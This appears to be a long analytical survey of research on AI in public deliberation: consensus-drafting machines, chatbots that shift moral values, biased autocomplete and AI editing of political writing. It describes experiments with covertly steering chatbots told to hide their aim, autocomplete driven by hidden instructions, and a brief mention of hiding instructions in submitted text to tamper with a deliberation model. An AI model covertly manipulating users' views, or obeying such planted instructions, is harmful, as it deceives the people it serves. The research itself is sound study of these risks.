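In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) think language models could improve informal public debate, for example by helping people find information or making online arguments less hostile. But they would keep the models well away from formal decisions.

Their main reason is that a democracy has to give the losing side grounds to accept the result. A majority vote does this well because anyone can understand it and check the count. When a language model writes a consensus statement, the losers can't inspect how it got from their opinions to the outcome. They can't be sure that the model is unbiased or that nobody has tampered with it. If the stakes were high, people would have an incentive to tamper, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in the text they submit.

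Lazar and Manuali doubt the results of such experiments for another reason. Participants discuss matters that mostly do not affect them directly, in a setting that encourages goodwill, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any method of deliberation would look attractive under those conditions. They also doubt that politics is short of compromise proposals, and think powerful groups usually lack a reason to accept one. Finally, they value the experience of changing one's mind through contact with an opponent, which a private exchange with a machine cannot offer.

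They cite the Habermas Machine only as a related example, and the objection about opacity applies less to it than to some other systems. Its election follows a published rule, so Ben could check the arithmetic by which Half beat Homes, but not why the model predicted that Carol would prefer Half or why it drafted nothing about building above the car park. Tessler and colleagues present the voting rule as a transparent control that a community could adjust, for instance to give minorities more weight. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a compromise, but only the last step of the process is transparent.

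Their plan for very large groups is partly an answer to this. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, merge those statements in groups of ten, and then merge the ten results into one. Residents could read their own table's statement and see what became of it at each level. But if the four people who need the path to the clinic sit at four different tables, each is outnumbered nine to one. Even if all four tables' statements mention the path, it could still be dropped in either of the next two rounds, when they are merged with statements that don't mention it.

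The two sides are closer on formal power than they first appear. Tessler and colleagues do not intend the machine to make binding policy by itself. They concede that the method relies on people being sincere, and that participants might learn to misstate their opinions to get a better result. They also leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real. The two sides still disagree about how much influence a non-binding proposal can have. A council would find it hard to ignore a statement that 80% of an assembly had endorsed, so the rules for drafting it need nearly as much scrutiny as the rules for the final vote.

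### More delegation, or less

The data from the 2024 experiments are public, but nobody seems to have independently repeated the experiments with new participants. Later designs have changed how much participants do themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for participants, who would otherwise have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This would save people time, but it would also remove their own critiques unless they still checked what their representatives had said.

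*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach, in which a chatbot asks people questions before they talk to each other. The paper is by a DeepMind team that includes Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's designers. The chatbot helped people set out their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The team told it to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, some wrote answers to similar questions, and some watched an unrelated video.

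Discussions scored higher after participants used the chatbot, with a standardised effect of 0.31 compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. People scored higher for justifying their claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build agreement. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people on the other side, which is close to what Sætra had wanted researchers to measure. One reason for caution is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both questioned the participants and scored their discussions, though the researchers compared its scores with those of a second model and, for 108 messages, with human judgements.

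The chatbot also changed when people's opinions shifted. Among people who had used it, opinions shifted after the private conversation, before anyone had heard from another participant, rather than after the group discussion as in the other two conditions. A chatbot that only asks questions can therefore still affect what people think through its choice of questions. But these participants then had to defend their views to two other people, who could ask questions that the chatbot had not.

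## Chatbots that discuss moral dilemmas: three experiments from 2026

A chatbot that questions people before a discussion can change their opinions, but an opinion about facial recognition depends on beliefs as well as values. Three experiments from 2026 tried to measure values more directly. In one, people discussed everyday dilemmas with ordinary chatbots instructed not to recommend anything. In the other two, researchers gave the chatbot a moral theory to apply or told it which way to push people. No council ran these chatbots, but a resident who asks a council's system what she should consider about the park would be having a similar conversation.

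### Measuring values with portraits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Openness to change, which covers independence, novelty and pleasure, lies opposite conservation, which covers security, tradition and conformity. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers care for other people and for nature. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience conflicts between these groups of values.

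Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these priorities indirectly. It describes other people, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one from 1 to 6. A short version quoted in *Beyond stone and timber*, a study of how people see historic buildings, includes portraits of someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do, and someone who thinks it is important to look after the environment. The longest version has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 narrow values, which researchers combine into the four groups.

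Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores. A rating of 5 for power from someone whose average is 5 then shows the same priority as a 3 from someone whose average is 3. The adjusted scores are like value weights, because one value can gain importance only if others lose some.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, reduced the four groups to a single score for how far a person puts personal concerns ahead of social ones:

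personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of openness and self-enhancement portraits in the 19-portrait forms they used. Suppose a resident averages 4 for openness, 3 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her score is 3.57 − 4.50 = −0.93, so she leans towards social concerns. If she then rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one step higher, her score rises by 0.43 to −0.50.

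### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In the experiment, 200 US adults gave advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. A man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. An 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. A 23-year-old who looked after a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away. In each dilemma, someone's own aims conflicted with their ties to other people, and none of the dilemmas was political.

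Participants took the dilemmas in varying order. For each, they read the story, wrote at least 30 words of advice and rated 19 portraits they had not seen before. They had no AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text by the same three models that only restated the considerations in the story.

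The chatbots had instructions to act as thinking partners, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions named no values and banned the chatbots from advocating any. Every conversation began with the same question, asking for the main things worth weighing.

Scores for personal focus rose more after these conversations than after the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The standardised effects were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. ChatGPT's effect equals the change in the example above, where the resident moved three answers up one step each. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, as people rated achievement and power as more important, which reduced the relative importance of everything else. Their original ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, hardly changed.

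By the third dilemma, the difference between the chatbot groups and the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, no more than chance would produce. About a third of that narrowing came from the control group, whose scores had kept drifting upwards. The third round took only about six minutes, so the effect disappeared quickly. The round also involved a new dilemma, which may have drawn attention away from what the conversation had emphasised. No group waited without reading a new dilemma, so we can't tell whether time or the new story removed the effect.

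The chatbot group and the fixed-text group both read a dilemma, saw text that they knew came from AI, wrote advice and filled in the same questionnaire, so none of those steps alone explains the difference between them. But the chatbot group spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma and may have come across considerations that the fixed text left out. The cause could be the extra thinking, the back-and-forth or the new considerations. A group that spent the extra minutes writing answers to set questions, like the one in DeepMind's experiment on AI-guided reflection, would have helped to separate these explanations.

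Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on values from their training. Earlier studies have found that commercial language models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, and all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. Their explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how often the models raised each consideration. A simpler explanation is that an adviser who wants to help someone decide whether to take a job will ask about that person's ambitions, as a friend might.

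It is also unclear whether the shift affected the advice people gave. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured taking the job or staying. Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so their impressions of it could not have revealed the shift.

### How raising a consideration changes its weight

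Someone who asks a chatbot what to consider is asking it to choose which considerations to mention. Mentioning green space less often than housing in a briefing is a milder form of leaving green space out.

Suppose the resident's lasting weights are still 0.5 each for affordability and green space, and that her attention to each is proportional to the number of points the system raises about it. The system lists four points about housing and two about green space, so affordability temporarily has a weight of two-thirds and green space one-third. With the original estimates of each option's effects, building scores 0.43 and keeping the park scores 0.33. She now prefers the homes, although the system said nothing false and made no recommendation.

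If her weights return to 0.5 each within the hour, she will prefer the park again, but by then she may have sent the council a comment in favour of building.

A rule that every side gets the same number of points would help, but someone must still decide what counts as a point. Officials make a similar decision when they merge themes in a consultation, but a resident's chatbot makes it before she has formed her view, and probably makes it a little differently for her neighbour.

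### A chatbot with a hidden direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot raise considerations chosen to change people's moral judgements. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, they spoke for five minutes with a chatbot based on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

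If a user's first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, and if it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it. At exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal its aim. To make users stricter, it was to bring up points such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences. To make them more lenient, it was to bring up the pressure on the person who did the act, or the chance to put things right. It was to do both through questions and comparisons, without judging the user.

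| Average rating (9 is most immoral) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed to be stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed to be more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the intended directions, but the published effect sizes are wrong. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Neither can be a standardised effect, because an effect that large in 26 people would produce a P value far below one in a million, and the paper reports 0.008. The P values would make sense if the printed figures were the standard deviations of the individual changes. The standardised effect would then be the average change divided by its standard deviation, or 1.48 / 2.269 = 0.65.

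Recalculated this way, the effect of the push towards strictness was 0.79 straight after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later. For the push towards leniency, it was 0.61 and then 0.64. These effects are still substantial, though they are not directly comparable with those of Rahman and colleagues, who divided by the spread of people's scores. The recalculated figures do not support the abstract's claim that the influence grew stronger over the two weeks. The paper's own tests also found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

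### When ratings drift back by themselves

Using the first rating to decide which way the chatbot argues creates another problem. Someone who usually rates the manager's behaviour at 6 might give it an 8 on a bad day. The chatbot argues for leniency, and two weeks later the rating is 6 again. The person has only gone back to their usual view, which statisticians call regression to the mean, but the change looks like persuasion. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, this effect would look like success in both directions.

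Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the acts in the harmless chats into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Neither group of ratings changed significantly right after the chat, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect. But people can easily remember and repeat a rating they gave five minutes earlier, so drift is more likely to show up after two weeks.

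Two weeks later, ratings above 5 in the harmless control chats had fallen without any persuasion, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings below 5 had tended to rise. The researchers argue that the chatbot's effect lasted because the ratings it had lowered stayed low while the control ratings fell. But if the control ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking.

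A better estimate would compare each group's change from the first rating to the last. Suppose the persuaded ratings fell by 0.67 points and control ratings that started equally high fell by 0.40. The chatbot would then be responsible for only 0.27 of the 0.67 points. Some of the two-week effect is probably drift, but the paper does not report this comparison, so we don't know how much.

The overall measure of persuasion does not solve the problem. It counts every movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so drift from both ends of the scale adds up. But for the harmless chats, it averages rises and falls, which can cancel out.

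The harmless chats also never mentioned the act, so they cannot show whether the hidden direction mattered or whether any five-minute discussion of the manager would have moved people towards the middle. A comparison with a third chatbot that discussed the act without a direction would have answered that question.

The title refers to "moral values", but a rating of one manager's behaviour is closer to an attitude. If the chatbot had changed how much people cared about fairness at work, we might expect them to want a different punishment for the manager. Their ratings of deserved punishment showed no consistent change, though the chatbot had no instructions to change them. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the influence, but people can like a chatbot and still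 realise that it is trying to influence them.

### Rules, outcomes and what people reject

A more general measure is the pattern across many judgements. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing (deontology), and the other from whatever outcome was best overall (utilitarianism). The researchers measured how far people leaned towards each approach before and after discussing 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots.

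The study uses ten dilemmas in which a harmful act does more good than damage and ten in which it does not. Someone who follows a rule against harm would reject the act in all 20, but someone who judges by outcomes would reject it only in the second ten. Both sets are needed because people may accept harm for a greater good either for the sake of the outcome or because harm doesn't bother them much, and the first set alone could not distinguish these reasons.

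Call U the chance that outcomes decide a person's answer, and D the chance that a rule decides it when outcomes do not. The method, which psychologists call process dissociation, assumes that

share rejected when the harm is not worth it = U + (1 − U) × D

share rejected when the harm does more good = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that are not worth it and five of the ten that do more good has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Someone who rejects six of the first ten and five of the second has a U of 0.1 and a D of 0.56. Both reject half the harms that would do more good, but the second person cares less about both rules and outcomes. D cannot be calculated for people whose U is exactly 1, because the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers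 excluded the few who answered that way.

In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with the chatbot they had been given at random and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Lyu and colleagues report the scores on a scale where the usual spread between people is about 1:

| Inclination | Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
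|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards rules | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Towards rules | Outcomes | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Towards outcomes | Rules | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Towards outcomes | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it represented and had little effect on the other. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by a standardised effect of 0.90 on rules and 0.98 on outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference on rules had shrunk by about 40%, although the abstract reports "only slight decay".

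This study had no group without a chatbot, but regression to the mean is not a good explanation for its results. The two groups started at almost the same level and were assigned their chatbots at random, so regression should have affected both equally. Memory is a bigger concern. Participants exchanged an average of about 49 messages with the chatbot about these 20 dilemmas, then faced the same 20 two weeks later, and some may have remembered their earlier verdicts. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas in the last session would have been a better test of whether people had adopted a principle.

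### From dilemmas to policies

A second study tested whether the conversations also affected political judgements. It had 274 US participants, including a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who had talked with the rules chatbot leaned more towards rules (a standardised effect of 0.77) and less towards outcomes (−0.75). People who had talked with the outcomes chatbot again leaned more towards outcomes (0.67). Everyone then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, none of which the chatbots had discussed.

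The rules chatbot made people more inclined to think in terms of rules, which in turn lowered their support for the policies. This indirect effect appeared in voting intentions on all 11 policies and in agreement with ten. The estimated effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They did not favour one political side, since the policies included freedom to have an abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and compulsory organ donation. The outcomes chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules avoid backing changes that might violate one, while people who think about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy would achieve.

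These are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than a difference between the groups' average support for a policy. The researchers multiplied the chatbot's effect on an inclination by the link between that inclination and support for the policy. For abortion, the rules chatbot raised the inclination by 0.63 points and the indirect effect on agreement was −0.52, which implies that agreement was about 0.8 points lower for each extra point of inclination. Random assignment supports the estimate of the chatbot's effect on the inclination, but not the estimate of the link between the inclination and agreement. Religious people, for example, may lean towards rules and oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

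Participants may also have got used to saying no. Under a strict rule against harm, the act is wrong in all 20 dilemmas, but judged by outcomes it is acceptable in half of them. People who had repeatedly agreed with a chatbot that an act was wrong might have been more willing to reject the 11 policies as well. All the policies were new, so participants could have opposed them because of moral rules, caution about change or this habit. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking some participants about repealing a policy instead of introducing it. The answer matters to a council that uses a system with strict rules of its own, because the system could make residents more cautious about every plan without discussing any of them.

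### One value used to argue both ways

An earlier experiment dealt directly with a political question. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One had instructions to persuade them to favour lower spending, another to persuade them to favour higher spending, and the third to stay neutral.

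Average support for spending fell by 0.44 points after participants talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts and rose by 0.18 after they talked with the one that argued for increases. It also fell by 0.25 after the neutral chatbot, and only the chatbot that argued for increases differed significantly from the neutral one. The researchers conclude that "value-framing alone" can influence people, but both persuasive chatbots also had explicit instructions to persuade. To isolate the effect of framing, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that used the same value without taking a side, or one that argued for a side without using the value.

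Both persuasive chatbots appealed to the same value, fiscal responsibility. One presented defence cuts as a way to reduce deficits, and the other presented defence as essential spending. A participant could therefore change her mind because her beliefs about what defence spending achieves had changed, while caring about fiscal responsibility as much as before. Chatbots can also change policy attitudes through factual argument.

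Participants also answered questions about spending on schools, crime prevention, science and the environment, which provide a test like the question about the disused depot. If people had started to give fiscal responsibility more weight, their views on these budgets should have changed too, but the three groups did not differ significantly on any of them. The chatbots seem to have changed what people thought about defence rather than how they judge public spending in general.

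Wise and colleagues report that many people reacted against a chatbot whose politics differed from theirs, but their data give this limited support. After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. They also count 32 of 62 liberals as reacting against the chatbot that argued for increases, although those 32 had not changed their answers. Another 23 liberals moved towards its position. The researchers excluded 178 of their 514 recruits because of connection errors, short conversations or unfinished surveys. If annoyed participants were more likely to leave, the results would underestimate resistance.

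### Lasting values or a passing emphasis

The four experiments seem to disagree about how long a chatbot's influence lasts, but they measured different things.

| Study | What it measured | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | General value priorities | Minutes later, new dilemma and portraits | No detectable difference |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rules and outcomes across 20 dilemmas | Two weeks later, same dilemmas | A smaller difference |
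| Teng and colleagues | The immorality of particular acts | Two weeks later, same acts | Still changed, partly through drift |
| Wise and colleagues | Preferred defence spending | None | Unknown |

The most general measure changed for the shortest time. This may be because people remember their conclusion about a particular case longer than they keep a new set of priorities. It may also be because the chatbots with lasting effects argued for a principle or pushed towards a target, while the thinking partners did neither. The experiments differ in both respects, so we can't tell from them which matters more. A researcher could find out by giving half the participants a neutral chatbot and half a persuasive one, then testing everyone two weeks later with old dilemmas, new dilemmas and the Schwartz questionnaire.

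People's values do not usually change much. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz’s Value Orientations*, which covers 25 groups of adults, found that people who scored higher than others on a value tended to keep doing so, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Ten minutes with ChatGPT would probably not change people's values more than such transitions do. More likely, someone who has just discussed a promotion recognises a little more of herself in a portrait of an ambitious person. The questionnaire probably measures both her lasting values and whatever is on her mind, and one measurement cannot separate them.

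A temporary change in which values someone emphasises still matters if it happens while she is deciding. Rahman and colleagues cite research suggesting that the values active during a judgement best predict the choice. Someone who always consults a chatbot before deciding would make every decision under its temporary influence, even if her lasting values never changed. The experiments cannot show whether repeated shifts accumulate or whether people get used to them, because no participant used a chatbot for months.

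### Whether a person would do the same

None of the four experiments included a human conversation partner, so they can't show that AI changes values any more than a person would. Psychologists have also changed people's reported values without AI. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with university students, and found that various short tasks could do this. Rahman and colleagues describe the effects in such experiments as small to medium, similar to their own, and cite a 30-minute exercise whose effect lasted at least four weeks. That exercise targeted particular values, which Rahman and colleagues' thinking partners did not.

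Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may have a longer-lasting influence than people, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. This comparison is weak because adjusting an opinion to match a group is different from spending five minutes discussing the reasons for it. A good human discussion might also have effects two weeks later. A direct test would give trained volunteers the same instructions, dilemmas and amount of time as the chatbot.

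I would be surprised if the volunteers had no effect.

Friends, colleagues and facilitators also choose what to bring up but, like the 100 independent advisers in the earlier example, they would not all push people in the same direction. The three commercial chatbots all moved people towards personal concerns, and their effects were similar enough that the data are consistent with a single shared direction. If a council's system had a similar tendency, thousands of residents using it on the same evening might give slightly more weight to their own house prices or their own chance of getting a flat.

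### What the content and effect tests find

The two chatbots with moral theories fail the content test because they argued from claims about what people ought to do. The chatbots that argued for a larger or smaller defence budget also fail it. The thinking partners' instructions would pass the test, but people's priorities still changed. Banning recommendations and value claims is therefore not enough to prevent chatbots from influencing how much weight people give to different values.

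The chatbot with the hidden direction is harder to detect. A transcript in which it asks whether the manager was under pressure and whether anyone could reverse the promotion might look neutral. An auditor would have to compare it with a conversation about the same manager in which the user started with a low rating. There, the chatbot would ask about harm instead of excuses. The content test needs this comparison because the value judgement lies in the choice of questions.

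The thinking partners fail the effect test straight after the conversation but pass it one task later. For a council, the measurement taken closest to when a resident votes or sends a comment matters more. If the chatbot and the comment form are on the same page, residents comment while the emphasis of the conversation is still fresh.

A council could test its own system by randomly giving some residents the chatbot and others a fixed list of the same considerations, with equal time to think. It could ask both groups about the park and the depot immediately and again a week later. It could also let residents save a comment and confirm or change it the next day, after they have had time to remember points the chatbot did not raise.

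## AI that words and explains political opinions: autocomplete and Grok on X

An AI system can affect a public comment without having a conversation. Autocomplete offers the next few words while a resident types, and an "explain" button adds background to what someone else has written. Neither recommends anything, and most people use both to save time.

### Autocomplete that favours one side

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two preregistered experiments on autocomplete in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote a short essay about a public issue, and some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example. When someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal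 because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describe the two designs:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Issue | Standardised tests in education | The death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
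| Side the assistant took | For testing | Liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms, conservative on felons' votes and fracking |
| Comparison groups | No assistant, or a list of the AI's arguments to read before writing | No assistant, a warning before writing, or an explanation afterwards |
| When researchers asked for opinions | After writing | Weeks before writing, and after |

In the first experiment, people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), than people who wrote alone. In the second experiment, the attitudes of people who had the assistant moved towards its side compared with weeks earlier, while the attitudes of people who wrote alone did not change. The assistant took the liberal side on two issues and the conservative side on the other two, so a general drift to the left or right cannot explain the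 result.

People who read a list of arguments changed their attitudes less than those who wrote with the autocomplete assistant. If autocomplete worked only by presenting things people had not considered, the list should have worked about as well. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because people saw the list before writing and could skim it, while the suggestions appeared where they were looking as they wrote.

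Few participants noticed anything wrong. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most said the assistant had not influenced them.

The researchers expected warnings to help because warnings had protected people against misinformation in other studies. They told some participants before the writing task that the assistant would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift. A resident who reads such a warning learns that the suggestions lean one way, but not what she would have written without them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion to work. Disclosure has, however, reduced persuasion by chatbots that argue openly.

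### How a suggestion becomes an opinion

The design goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant that praised social media, and a third had one that criticised it. Before each suggestion, the software inserted a hidden instruction just ahead of the writer's latest sentence, which kept the suggestions on the assigned side even when the writer argued the opposite.

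Afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The standardised effect on these answers was about 0.2 in each direction, and the effect on the posts themselves was 0.5. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote more than the opinions they reported afterwards, which matters for a consultation because officials see only the writing.

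The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished quickly, so convenience explains some of it. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side, with a standardised effect of 0.34. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

Psychologists have several explanations for how writing something can change a person's opinion. According to self-perception theory, people partly work out their own views by observing what they do. A resident who has just written three sentences in favour of the homes may conclude that she supports them. She may instead feel uncomfortable that her comment doesn't match her opinion and change the opinion to fit, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. A third possibility, biased scanning, is that the arguments for the homes are fresher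 in her memory when someone asks what she thinks. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the new experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Roughly 30% of people in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes still shifted, and any explanation has to account for this too. These people chose not to accept suggestions, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main comparison. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's side than average, which would make their shift look smaller than it was.

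Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Reactive Writers*. They showed 19 people replays of their writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking at each point, then analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause in typing, typically two seconds, and often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to write. People then focused on judging the suggestion and building on it. Seeing a suggestion about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for copied text. So a writer can reject a suggestion's wording and still take up its topic. The people interviewed felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

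In the park example, a suggestion about rents that appears while the resident pauses may replace a thought about green space, with much the same effect as a briefing that leaves green space out. The experiments measured attitudes, so they cannot show whether anyone's values changed. They also measured attitudes soon after the writing, and nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use.

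### Drafting a consultation response with ordinary AI

The assistants in these experiments had instructions to take a side. ChatGPT has no such instructions when a resident asks it to help with her comment, but it can still change how she comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on political proposals, which each person gave as a rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of the three, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

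People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. More than half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better, much as participants in the moral graph trial said of their values cards. But the 10,017 people who read the paragraphs, without knowing that AI was involved, formed a different impression of the writers:

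| How the writer seemed | Change with AI (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated, richer and much more likely to be native English speakers. Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But when the researchers showed a new group a pop-up message saying that AI tends to do this, people edited the AI's version no more often and liked it just as much.

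For a council, the change in emotion may matter as much as the change in opinion. The people who need the step-free path to the clinic have good reason to be angry. If AI makes their comments more cheerful, an official may underestimate how badly they would be affected, even if the comments still include every fact.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. This may differ from the result of Röttger and colleagues because they always gave the AI the writer's position, which it could sharpen, whereas people who let AI answer a question for them may get a cautious essay. The paper also reports that AI changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati,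 Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI polishing keeps the core content and mainly makes styles more alike. Both findings can be true if the changes are small. For example, changing "the council might consider homes" to "the council should build homes" keeps the subject but changes the opinion.

Mor Naaman, the senior author of the autocomplete experiments, uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This probably protects his thinking better than his text, which AI can still distort. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points when it worked from only a rating. When it worked from the writer's full paragraph, it changed them by an average of 6.0 points when asked to "improve" the text and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it. A resident who writes first therefore avoids about half of the distortion.

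Developers could remove more of the extremity that AI adds, but they have little reason to. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Having it write several versions and choosing the one that software predicted would be closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by about half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the wording that made writers seem extreme also made them seem clear and confident, and people preferred the AI's text less often with this method (49% of the time instead of 59%).

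### How a small bias could spread

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, studied what might happen when many people use the same AI to edit what they write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, first released in May 2026, they began by asking nine language models to improve real posts from Twitter, now X, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The posts took a side on subjects such as feminism, abortion and atheism. Software scored each post before and after editing, from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour).

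Most models moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. If they had only made posts livelier, supporters' posts would have become more favourable and opponents' posts less favourable by similar amounts, and the changes would have roughly cancelled out. Google's Gemma made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion and every other topic in the Twitter set except atheism. The models expressed positive opinions about atheism when asked directly but tended to make posts about it less favourable, so a chatbot's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits.

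To study what such edits could do over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard description of how people influence each other's opinions. In each round, everyone reads their neighbours' messages, which AI has edited, and updates their own opinion:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited messages

Here λ (lambda) is stubbornness, which runs from 0 to 1 and says how strongly people hold on to their starting opinion. The average gives more weight to neighbours who have more influence. In its simplest version, the AI edits every message by the same rule:

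edited message = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

ν (nu) is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is how much of the original opinion the AI keeps. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes their own mind.

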